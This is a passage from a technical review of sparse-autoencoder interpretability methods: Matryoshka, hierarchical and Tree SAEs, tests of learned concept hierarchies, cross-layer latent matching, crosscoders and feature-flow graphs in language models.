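The latents for female names and for "Lily" show why this discourages absorption. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, both are active with strength 1, and the narrow prefix contains only the female-name latent. If that latent stays off on "Lily", the prefix reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2; if it fires, the error is 1. The full dictionary reconstructs the token perfectly either way. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it adds 1 to the loss each time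 "Lily" appears.

Bussmann and colleagues saw this effect in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not fire on either name, and each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its general latent still fired on both names.

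One study compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs on Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, against 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. When its reconstructions were fed back into the language model, the model's predictions worsened about as much as with the other designs, at least at larger L0.

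They also tested how well the single most relevant latent identified a category in 35 classification tasks, on topics such as professions, sentiment and programming languages. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level and beat all the other designs when few latents were active. Matryoshka SAEs also did best in tests that remove latents. In one of these, the researchers trained a classifier for professions on biased data in which, for example, nurses were always women, then removed the gender latents and checked whether the classifier recognised professions more accurately. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, nearly all of the Matryoshka SAEs' scores rose or held steady, while those of other designs often fell. On models trained only on board games, however, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did slightly worse when many latents were active.

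Nesting reduces absorption but worsens reconstruction. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the narrow prefixes less weight in the loss, the language model's predictions improved but absorption got worse. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this trade-off with a penalty instead of nesting. They treat each latent's activations over a batch as a vector and add its length to that of the latent's nearest neighbour by decoder cosine. If one latent covers a concept on 25 tokens with strength 1, its vector has length 5. If two latents cover 16 and 9 of these tokens instead, the lengths are 4 and 3, which add up to 7, so the penalty is higher when the concept is split. The penalty is weighted by the squared cosine, so it may have little effect on an absorbing latent such as "short", whose direction is mostly different from that of the letter S.

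Neither method records which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. The position of a Matryoshka latent indicates roughly how general it should be, but building a tree still requires comparing activations. Bussmann and colleagues built their trees from separately trained dictionaries by comparing latents on the tokens where the candidate child fires. When a child had several possible parents, they kept only the most similar one.

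Nesting also does not make latents the same from one dictionary to the next. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address this by carrying latents over. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, kept the latents that together accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the model's next-token predictions, and restarted training with those latents' encoder rows frozen. After seven cycles, they took the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles and built them into new dictionaries at several sparsity levels. These dictionaries share only the encoder rows of those latents. Each training run learns new thresholds and decoder directions, so a carried-over latent may still differ between dictionaries in how often it fires and what it adds to the reconstruction.

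### Mixed latents in a narrow prefix

The nested loss relies on a narrow dictionary learning clean general latents, but hedging is strongest in narrow dictionaries. In the earlier hedging example, where a parent feature is present on 25% of inputs and its child on a fifth of those, a lone latent tilts about 13 degrees from the parent's direction towards the child's.

Suppose that latent is now the narrow prefix of a Matryoshka SAE, and a child latent joins it in the full dictionary. If we ignore the sparsity limit, the best angle is the one that maximises

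$$0.20\cos^2\theta+0.05\,(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2-0.20\sin^2\theta$$

The first two terms are what the narrow prefix reconstructs, as before. The last term is the error the tilt causes in the full dictionary when the parent is present alone. The maximum is at about 7 degrees, so the second reconstruction roughly halves the tilt. With five prefixes and the parent in the first, the tilt is about 3 degrees if the child first appears in the second prefix and about 11 if it first appears in the last. The tilt stays above zero as long as some prefix contains the parent without the child.

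Bussmann and colleagues' own simulation is consistent with this. Their Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with small overlaps between different features, while the standard SAE strongly mixed parents and children.

A small tilt matters little for detecting the parent, but it can affect the parent's label. At 7 degrees, the parent latent fires about 12% more strongly on inputs that contain the child than on other inputs, so a labelling model that reads only the strongest examples would see mostly inputs that contain the child. The child latent's direction also shifts to offset the tilt, and its cosine with the parent's true direction is about −0.12.

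### Giving every child a parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to each latent of an ordinary TopK SAE. They start from earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that a language model's vector for "corgi" is roughly the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. These second vectors lie in a space with few dimensions. In a hierarchical SAE (H-SAE), the reconstruction is therefore

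$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\Big(z_j\,d_j+\Pi_j^{up}\,\text{SAE}_j(\Pi_j^{down}x)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi_j^{down}$ maps the activation vector into parent $j$'s own small space, and $\Pi_j^{up}$ maps the result back. Each parent's small SAE runs only if that parent is among the $k$ active parents, and it keeps only its strongest child. To make the parents meaningful by themselves, the loss also includes 0.1 times the error from reconstructing the input with the parents alone.

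Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs with 16 or 64 children per parent on a billion residual-stream vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in several languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than TopK SAEs and needed little extra computation, since most of the small SAEs are idle on any one token.

The main example is a parent latent for marriage that fires on "nuptials", the Serbian word "svadba" and the Hindi word "Shaadi". Its children include latents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. But one of the children's strongest examples is about a proposed tie-up between Oracle and another company, which shares only vocabulary with marriage.

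The H-SAE design allows each child only one parent, so a latent that narrows two concepts cannot be placed under both. It also prevents two children of the same parent from being active on the same token. A parent is almost never active without a child, even when the text is about marriage in general.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, allow more than two levels and let training choose the links. Their latents sit in layers, which are levels of the dictionary and not layers of the language model, and each latent may have a parent in any lower one. If $z_i$ is the activation that the encoder computes for latent $i$, and $p(i)$ is its parent, the activation after gating is

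$$z_i^*=\begin{cases}z_i & \text{if } z_{p(i)}^*>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Latents without a parent fire freely. The loss is nested as in a Matryoshka SAE, with one reconstruction from each layer combined with the layers below it.

During training, the researchers periodically reassign children that have stopped firing. For each possible parent, they add up the loss on the inputs where that parent is active, then assign more children to the parents with the largest totals. This places children where there is error left to reduce, without checking that their meanings are related to their parents'. Halfway through training, children that are still dead lose their parents and can fire freely.

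Cao and colleagues mainly studied layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents. Their Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and reconstructed the activations more closely. Children of the same parent fired together at a rate below 3%, so they are rarely duplicates of one another, though unrelated latents would also seldom fire together. In one example tree, company names branch off from a more general latent, and lower levels of the tree divide the concepts further.

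### When a parent covers its child but means something else

Cao and colleagues found that containment, which they call activation coverage, often links latents with unrelated meanings. One latent in a Tree SAE fires on about 20% of tokens and completely covers many narrower latents, but they could not identify a theme for it. Another fires on "today", "morning" and "weekdays". A search by containment finds three children for it. Two are plausible, including one that fires on Monday, but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". It counts as a child because the time latent is weakly active on those words.

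They therefore add a test based on directions. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, take the probe's direction $d^*$ as the child's true concept, and compute

$$S=\min\big(d^*\!\cdot d_{child},\ d^*\!\cdot d_{parent}\big)$$

The score is high only if both decoder directions help to reconstruct the concept. The political latent fails because its probe has little in common with the time latent's direction. Directions alone would not be enough either. A latent that fires on prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" has a better direction score for the Monday latent than the time latent does, although it does not cover Monday's uses.

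To compare designs, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each SAE and counted a parent-child pair as hierarchical if both latents' decoder directions were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had considerably more such pairs than Matryoshka, TopK and matching-pursuit SAEs. A matching-pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Within Tree SAEs, the built-in links did slightly better than a search by activations. The researchers acknowledge that some built-in pairs still fail the test and that the rigid structure leaves many latents dead.

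They also derive, for one parent and one child, that the nested loss discourages a parent that is unrelated to the child's concept. But by their formula, if the parent's and child's directions are perpendicular, the loss is lowest when the parent's direction equals the child's concept and the child adds nothing. The other inputs that a parent helps to reconstruct must therefore be what keeps it general, and this analysis leaves them out.

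The decoder cosine between parent and child is close to zero in these SAEs. For pairs with complete containment, its average magnitude was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. This agrees with the earlier pet example.

### Seven tests of a learned hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to several designs, using images instead of text. It derived seven requirements from research on taxonomies and SAEs and scored each one without human labels.

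| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| A latent has a coherent theme | Average similarity of the images that activate it, weighted by activation |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links in which the child's theme score is higher |
| Siblings are related | Similarity between the images that activate them most |
| A child's activity implies its parent's | Containment |
| A parent is at least as active as its child | Share of inputs, among those where both fire, on which this holds |
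| A parent usually appears with a child | Share of the parent's inputs on which some child fires |
| Their strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, when a child fires |

The theme, specificity and sibling scores were checked on the known class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The child class was rated more specific than its parent in 94% of links.

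The SAEs had about 6,100 latents, with 64 active at a time. Grandien and colleagues trained them on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2, and from the residual stream of Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also reads images. Only the H-SAE has built-in links between parents and children. For the other designs, the researchers linked two latents if at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by strength, occurred while the parent was active. They then removed very small groups, parents with a huge number of children, and links that only repeated a longer path. The table gives averages for CLIP over three training runs. Its last column is the average Jaccard overlap between siblings.

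| Design | Latents in the graph | Links | Latents at level 3 or deeper | Sibling overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 | 0.024 |
| EWG-SAE (separate sparsity weights for groups of latents) | 974 | 2,641 | 3 | 0.008 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 | 0.320 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 | 0.000 |

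A matching-pursuit SAE produced no links on CLIP, probably because it picks each latent to explain what the previous ones left over, so similar latents rarely fire together.

The plain TopK SAE did well on specificity and sibling similarity without any hierarchical training, and about a third of its latents joined the graph. But the activation strengths of its parents and children were inconsistent, and parents often fired without any of their children. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE, which has nested widths, had more consistent activations, but its children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. In this test, lower absorption did not bring a clear order from general to specific.

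The nested-sparsity version trains one dictionary to reconstruct the input with 64 active latents, then 128, and so on up to all of them. It was the only design with a substantial hierarchy below the second level. One of its trees places chickens and angels under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. In another, "pool" covers both swimming pools and billiards, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the word for both. Some of the depth may be duplication, since about 1,700 of the dictionary's latents have a Jaccard overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

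The H-SAE had consistent co-activation by design, but its parents typically scored as more specific than their children. The score treats a latent with a less coherent theme as more abstract, so a child that fires on an assortment of unrelated images counts as broader than its parent, even though it fires on fewer images. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the quality of the children. One parent, for example, responds to kitchens and living rooms, while the images that activate one of its children most strongly have no visible theme.

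Their H-SAE may also differ in important ways from the one trained on text. It had 361 parents, 32 of which were active on each image, so the average parent fired on about 9% of images. The failure recurred with all three image models, but this does not establish that the children in Muchane and colleagues' text dictionaries are equally poor.

All the designs had some form of what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent stays on when the child fires but tends to weaken as the child strengthens. This weakening does not increase a TopK loss, as Peng and colleagues' rearranged sum shows. The correlation between parent and child strength was positive on average for every design, but each design had many groups in which it was negative.

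A child can, however, be stronger than its parent without this being a fault. An image of an egg may be much clearer evidence of an egg than of a chicken, so the strength scores are meaningful as averages but not as rules for single images. All seven scores also depend on automatic measures, such as the similarity of image embeddings, which may not agree with human judgement.

### What a built-in link guarantees

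In a Tree SAE, a latent with a parent can fire only when the parent does, so containment is exactly 1 for every linked pair, even on text unlike the training data. The same holds for an H-SAE if "active" means that the parent is among the selected $k$. Finding the pairs requires no cut-off or matching rule.

But this also makes containment useless as evidence about meaning. If a researcher assigned the political latent to the time latent and gated it, its containment would still be 1, and it would just stop firing wherever the time latent was inactive. The gate also makes the child miss whatever its parent misses. If the latent for words starting with S fails to fire on "short", a gated "short" latent cannot fire there either. A tiny positive activation in the parent is enough to open the gate, so soft absorption can still occur, with the parent barely active and the child representing nearly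 all of the parent's feature.

Evidence that a child narrows its parent has to come from something other than the parent-child link. Cao and colleagues' probe test provides some evidence based on the latents' directions, and examples that activate both latents provide some based on activations. Only an intervention on the language model can show whether it uses the parent's property when the child is active. The link also applies only to one dictionary. A second training run may learn different children or attach them to different parents, and a dictionary for another layer has its own tree.

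## How are latents matched from one layer to the next?

Latents for panic at layers 3 and 4 of a model normally belong to separate dictionaries. Researchers match such latents by comparing the dictionaries' weights or the latents' activations on the same text. They can also avoid matching by training one dictionary on several layers at once.

### Why layers are comparable, and why less so at a distance

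The residual stream is a running sum, so all layers share one vector space. Shi and colleagues point out that a direction written by an MLP at layer 5 stays in the sum until a later block cancels it. An SAE trained at layer 6 may therefore learn the same direction again, and the cosine similarity between decoder vectors from the two layers is meaningful.

Matching latents by direction across layers is meaningful only as long as the model keeps using the same direction for the same thing. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) compared activation vectors from adjacent layers over ten million tokens. After subtracting each layer's average vector, they found that the vectors were fairly similar between adjacent layers, and more so in larger models. But each block changes the vector a little, and the changes add up. The vectors also tend to grow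 longer with depth.

Transformer blocks can also move a feature from one direction to another. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, an Anthropic research note they describe as preliminary, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary that reads the residual stream before an MLP and reconstructs both that vector and the MLP's output. Some latents belonged only to the input, some only to the output, and some to both. The shared latents had two decoder directions, which were only weakly similar on average. The MLP seems to output many features in a new direction without changing what they respond to. Matching by direction would miss those features, even though the latents fire on the same tokens.

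### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, start from the idea that two layers' dictionaries contain much the same latents in a different order. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the reordering $P$ of layer B's latents that brings them closest to layer A's:

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_i \big\|d^{A}_i-d^{B}_{P(i)}\big\|^2$$

A standard assignment algorithm solves this one-to-one matching problem without using any text. In most experiments, the researchers also added the squared differences for the encoder rows and biases. In a comparison of layers 19 and 20, decoder directions alone worked about as well as the combination, while encoder rows alone worked badly.

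The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, one per layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 latents. They use JumpReLU, so latent $i$ stays off unless its input exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$. Balagansky and colleagues noticed that these thresholds grow with depth, as the activation vectors do, while the decoder directions keep similar lengths. They therefore fold the thresholds into the weights by dividing each encoder row and bias by $\theta_i$, multiplying the decoder direction by $\theta_i$, and setting the threshold to 1. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For example, a latent with a threshold of 10 and a direction of length 1 becomes one with a threshold of 1 and a direction of length 10. The new length is the size of the smallest contribution the latent can make when it fires.

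For directions of length 1, the folded difference between two latents is

$$\|\theta_i d_i-\theta_j d_j\|^2=\theta_i^2+\theta_j^2-2\,\theta_i\theta_j\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

In a one-to-one matching of two whole dictionaries, every $\theta^2$ appears once whatever the pairing, so only the last term affects which matching is chosen. The decoder part of the method maximises the sum of the cosines, and folding weights each cosine by $\theta_i\theta_j$, which gives priority to latents with high thresholds.

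The error is a poor score for a single pair because, by the same formula, it depends on the latents' thresholds as well as their cosine. Two latents with thresholds of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 have an error of 20, while two unrelated latents with thresholds of 2 have an error of 8. Balagansky and colleagues found that pairs with lower errors had more similar labels on average, but how well this holds for individual pairs depends on how much thresholds vary within a layer.

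### How good the matches were

Folded matching minimises the error measured on folded weights, so folding necessarily lowered that error. Two other scores also improved with folding, and they are better evidence that it helps. For the first, GPT-4o mini read the public labels of matched latents and rated each pair 1 (different), 2 (possibly related) or 3 (the same). The second was how likely two matched latents were to fire together.

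Hardly any pairs in the early layers were rated as having the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. The co-activation score followed a similar pattern but did not fall to zero. When the researchers matched layers 10, 12 and 20 directly with every later layer, the average rating declined gradually and stayed well above the bottom of the scale for about five layers. Chaining matches between adjacent layers worked nearly as well over short distances, but errors built up over longer ones.

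They also used the matches to skip a layer. They computed the latent activations at layer $t$, assigned each one to its matched latent in the next layer's dictionary, and used that dictionary's decoder to produce the vector for layer $t+1$. From layer 10 onwards, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. In a control without matching, they used the reconstruction from layer $t$ directly as the vector at layer $t+1$. Folded matching did about as well as this control in later layers and worse in earlier ones. Since skipping a layer does little harm even without matching, the test is weak evidence that the matched latents correspond.

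Match quality depended on sparsity. In a test of five SAEs with different L0 on each of layers 20 and 21, the translated activations explained the most variance at an L0 of about 70. SAEs with too few active latents reconstruct poorly, while those with more than 100 need a correct partner for every active latent, and wrong partners add noise. Matching also suffers when L0 differs between layers. The default SAEs have an L0 of 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, so a latent that is active at one layer often has no active counterpart at the next. Choosing SAEs with similar L0 at every layer raised the explained variance considerably.

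Uneven sparsity doesn't explain all of the early failures. From layer 5 to layer 9, L0 stays between 68 and 73, as steady as in the later layers, yet the labels of matched latents still rarely agree. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which makes their labels hard to compare.

The Gemma Scope SAEs share a seed, which Paulo and Belrose suspected helps SAE Match. The shared seed did not keep the latents in the same order, since pairing them by index without reordering gave a high error at every layer. Matching layers using SAEs trained with different seeds would show whether the shared seed helps in other ways.

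### Latents that pass through, appear or disappear

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared activations instead of weights in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They ran GPT-2 Small on ten million tokens and recorded the activations of 24,576 latents at each of its 12 layers. For each of the roughly six billion pairs of latents from adjacent layers, they computed the activation correlation, the Jaccard overlap and containment in both directions. They had tried decoder cosine similarity, but early results were unpromising.

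To compute Jaccard overlap and containment, the researchers counted a latent as active only when its activation exceeded 20% of its own maximum, because maximum activations differ widely between latents. They then drew graphs linking latents whose similarity exceeded a cut-off, such as a Jaccard overlap of 0.1, and used an algorithm to divide the graphs into communities of densely linked latents. Many communities are simple chains with one latent per layer, but others branch. For example, a latent at layer 2 fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a latent linked to it at layer 4 specialises in court evidence. Containment also finds latents with two parents in the previous layer. A layer-2 latent for lamb fires almost only where a layer-1 latent for sheep and another for the word "Lamb" are both active.

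Balcells and colleagues measured turnover by correlation, with a cut-off of 0.95. A latent passes through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer reaches the cut-off, and disappears otherwise. A latent appears if its correlation with every latent in the previous layer is below the cut-off. More than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers.

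One latent that responds to panic passes through layers 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 from each layer to the next. Its labels vary much more than its activations. The label is "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4. Another pair has a correlation of 0.992, but the earlier latent's label refers to a geographical location, while the later one's is "the term 'ria' in various contexts". The strongest examples show that both respond to "ria".

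This also matters for SAE Match, because its main test of meaning compares labels. A judge that saw only the labels for the "ria" latents would call them different, although their activations are almost identical. Some of the failures in Gemma's early layers may be labelling errors of this kind.

A latent with no counterpart in the next layer's dictionary might still be present in that layer's activations if the dictionary failed to represent it. Balcells and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the next layer's SAE reconstruction error pointed along the missing latent's direction. They found no sign of the latent there, and suggest that such latents may have split or merged. But the test measures only along the original direction, so it would miss a feature that the MLP had moved to another axis, a change that Lindsey and colleagues observed.

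They also tested whether earlier latents affect the later latents they correlate with, by setting an earlier latent to zero, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much the later latent changed. Pairs with higher correlation showed larger effects on average, though the relation was weak, especially for Jaccard overlap. Removing a single latent can understate its influence, since another latent may be enough to activate the later one.

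### Stability or turnover?

The papers seem to disagree about how long latents last, but their methods would give different answers even on the same model.

| | Balagansky and colleagues | Balcells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 Small |
| What they compare | SAE weights | Activations on ten million tokens |
| Partners per latent | Exactly one | None, one or several |
| Sign of a good match | Similar labels, low loss when skipping a layer | Correlation of at least 0.95 |

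Matching by permutation pairs every latent with one in the next layer, however poor the match. No latent can be counted as lost, and bad pairs only lower the average rating. Balcells and colleagues allow a latent to have no partner, so each weak match counts as one latent lost and another gained.

The 0.95 cut-off is also very strict. If one latent fires only where the other does, the square-root rule means it must fire at least 90% as often as the other for their correlation to reach 0.95. A latent that narrows slightly from one layer to the next can therefore fail. In one pair from GPT-2, the earlier latent is labelled "long number sequences" and the later one "phone numbers". Their correlation is 0.82, so this pair doesn't qualify the earlier latent as passing through, though a judge comparing the labels would probably call them related.

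Balcells and colleagues chose a correlation cut-off of 0.95 by reading the labels of random pairs of latents near a given correlation, judging whether the two labels meant the same thing, and raising or lowering the cut-off accordingly. They warn that the labels, which GPT-3.5 wrote, are often inaccurate. An inaccurate label can make a true match look false, so the cut-off is probably too high.

Some of the turnover between layers may come from SAE training rather than from the model, as in the comparisons between seeds. Estimating how much would require comparing two GPT-2 SAEs for the same layer using the same 0.95 rule.

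The papers also report opposite trends with depth, which are harder to explain. Matches in Gemma get better after layer 10, while turnover in GPT-2 increases towards the end. Labels alone cannot explain the difference, because Balagansky and colleagues' co-activation score also rises with depth. The cause may be a difference between the models or in the sparsity of their SAEs. It may also be that latents in late layers keep their general topic but change exactly where they fire.

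Later matching methods relax the one-to-one rule. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses optimal transport, a technique for finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. It assigns a weight to every pair of latents, so one latent can split its weight among several partners. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) tested a related method on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, matching consecutive layers, the middle layer with the last, and the first with the last. In each case, a language model rated more of this method's pairs as similar than those of the competing methods. But the test used 100 pairs per setting. It also compared captions that a language model had written for each latent separately, a weakness it shares with SAE Match's label ratings.

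### One dictionary for several layers

Researchers can avoid matching by training a single dictionary on several layers, but the result depends on what counts as the same latent at two layers. A multi-layer SAE requires a latent to have the same direction at every layer, while a crosscoder requires it to be active on the same tokens and lets its direction change between layers.

Lawson and colleagues trained multi-layer SAEs by treating the vector from each layer as a separate training example. All layers share one encoder and one decoder, so latent 500 is the same latent at layer 2 as at layer 4, and no matching is needed. They standardised the vectors and divided the reconstruction error by the variance, since otherwise the layers with the longest vectors would have dominated training. Most of their SAEs were for Pythia models, with 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream and 32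 active at a time.

Lawson and colleagues found that most latents were active at several layers over ten million tokens, but on any single token most were active at only one. That layer could change from token to token. They had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. They measured the spread across layers by the variance of the layer at which a latent fires, weighted by activation. If a latent fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 5 on the other half, the variance is 1 over all tokens and 0 on each single token. In the trained SAEs, the variance on single tokens was about 1% to 10% of the variance over all tokens.

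Changes in a feature's direction between layers could explain this, since a latent's direction is fixed and fits the feature less well as the feature's direction changes. The researchers tested this by passing each layer's vectors through the tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps that translate earlier layers into the coordinates of the last. Latent activity on a single token then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The limit of 32 active latents may also contribute, because a small change in the vector can cause a similar latent to replace one that was active at the previous layer.

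In a crosscoder, each latent has one activation per token for all layers, plus a separate decoder direction for each layer. With $x^\ell$ for the vector at layer $\ell$, Lindsey and colleagues compute

$$z=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{enc}\,x^{\ell}+b_{enc}\Big),\qquad \hat{x}^{\ell}=W^{\ell}_{dec}\,z+b^{\ell}_{dec}$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers and penalises each activation by the summed lengths of its decoder directions:

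$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell}\|x^\ell-\hat{x}^\ell\|^2+\sum_i z_i\sum_\ell\|d^{\ell}_i\|$$

The length of $d^\ell_i$ shows how strongly latent $i$ contributes at layer $\ell$. A latent that matters only at layers 4 to 7 has short directions at all other layers.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit of crosscoders with a hypothetical model that combines two features into a third and then keeps all three for several layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need only three. In a real 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. However, it took more computation to train, because a crosscoder needs as much computation as 18 SAEs that each have as many latents as the crosscoder. At large budgets, it needed about twice the computation of the SAEs to reach the same loss.

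For most of its latents, the decoder vector was longest at one layer and shorter before and after, often tapering gradually over many layers. The vectors' directions were more stable than chance but drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. Some latents persisted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. SAE Match would probably fail to match these latents beyond a few layers, and the cosine assumption behind the multi-layer SAE fails for them too.

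A crosscoder latent has a single activation per token, so its relative strength at each layer is the same for all tokens. If a feature appears at layer 3 on some tokens and at layer 5 on others, as Lawson and colleagues' results suggest, a crosscoder cannot represent it with one latent. Lawson and colleagues rejected a design of this kind because they wanted to follow a latent's activation from layer to layer, and expected the information at a token to change as attention brings in context.

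In another version, the weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. This version needs three to four times as many latents as the unrestricted one to do equally well, but it is more useful for tracing how the model computes one feature from another. A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that this avoids rediscovering the same feature at each layer, as separate transcoders would, but notes that a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute to train. The crosscoder in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) covers successive training snapshots of a model instead of its layers.

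### Do crosscoder latents really span layers?

Long decoder directions at many layers suggest that a latent spans them, but they show only where the crosscoder writes. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, also measured where it reads. They set the input from one layer to zero, recorded how much each latent's activation changed, and repeated this for every layer. If $S^\ell$ is the average relative change for layer $\ell$, a latent's functional coherence is

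$$c=\frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell}{\max_\ell S^\ell}$$

With eight layers, functional coherence runs from 1, when a latent depends on a single layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all of them. It averaged about 2 in the crosscoder for Pythia-410M, while the same ratio computed from decoder lengths averaged more than 7.

Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders mostly fail to learn features that span layers, which may be too strong. When a feature persists in the residual stream, the encoder can read it at one layer and the decoder can still reconstruct it at all eight, as a weakly causal crosscoder does by design. A functional coherence of 1 is therefore compatible with a feature that spans layers, and telling whether it does requires checking whether the feature is present at the other layers.

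Their alternative, the fmxcoder, builds each latent's weights at every layer from a small set of shared components. During training it also hides each layer's input with 5% probability but must still reconstruct every layer. A latent that reads only one layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden. Each change alone left functional coherence at about 2, and the two together roughly doubled it. The most coherent latents in Gemma 2 2B responded to groups such as US states or words for companions, while the least coherent detected digits and closing brackets.

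The fmxcoder's reconstruction error was 25% to 50% lower than a standard crosscoder's. On Gemma 2 2B, the average F1 on six classification tasks was 51 for the crosscoder, 65 for single-layer SAEs, and 73 for the fmxcoder, which reached 82 when trained without hiding layers. Making latents depend on more layers therefore did not improve classification, so the gain over the crosscoder comes mainly from the shared weights. These results come from one training run per model and eight middle layers. GPT-4o mini sorted the latents into concepts and surface patterns, and it does not always distinguish the two reliably.

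## What do feature-flow graphs show, and what do they miss?

Comparing the residual stream at two neighbouring layers can show that a latent is new at the later one, but not which part of the model produced it, because the attention block and the MLP both add to the stream in between. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) therefore also compares each latent with dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs. Repeating the comparison layer by layer gives a feature-flow graph, which links a latent to its closest matches in earlier layers and modules.

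### Building a graph

Whatever is in the residual stream after a layer must come from the stream before it, the attention output or the MLP output. With a separate SAE for each of these three vectors, the graph takes four steps to build:

1. Pick a latent from the dictionary for the stream after layer $L$ and take its decoder direction $f$, scaled to length 1.
2. In each of the other three dictionaries, find the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to $f$.
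3. Compare the three similarities to judge where the latent came from.
4. Move to the match in the previous residual stream and repeat, down to layer 0.

The similarity to dictionary $P$ is

$$s^{(P)}=\max_k\; f\cdot d^{(P)}_k$$

where $P$ is $R$ for the previous residual stream, $M$ for the MLP output or $A$ for the attention output. The procedure needs no text, and several latents can share one predecessor, which SAE Match does not allow. When Laptev and colleagues used both methods to translate latents from layer 14 to layer 15, the nearest neighbours explained more variance than the one-to-one matching.

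The three scores fall into four patterns:

| Case | Score for the previous residual stream | Score for the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | High | Low | The latent was already in the stream |
| Processed | High | High | A block changed or strengthened an existing latent |
| Newly made | Low | High | A block created the latent at this layer |
| Unexplained | Low | Low | No single match accounts for it |

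What counts as a high or low cosine depends on the layer. An unexplained latent may still come from other latents, since its direction may be a mixture of several and have a low cosine with each.

Laptev and colleagues mainly used the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries cover an earlier point inside the block, where vectors have 2,048 entries instead of the residual stream's 2,304. Cosine similarity between their latents and the residual stream's is therefore undefined, so the researchers trained their own attention SAEs.

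### The particle-physics graph

Their main example starts from latent 14548 after layer 24. Its label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, includes particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles. The table shows some of the latents on the path back to layer 0, with shortened labels.

| Layer | Latent in the residual stream | Matched MLP latent |
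|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in families | Punctuation and quotation marks |
| 4 | Particle physics and interactions | |
| 6 | Dark matter detection and experiments | |
| 7 | Particle physics measurements | Datasets and classification |
| 11 | W and Z bosons | |
| 12 | Measurements of quark interactions | |
| 16 | Metrics from particle physics experiments | |
| 17 | Gauge bosons and their interactions | Gauge theories and theoretical physics |
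| 20 | Particle physics and the Standard Model | Quantum mechanics and transformations |
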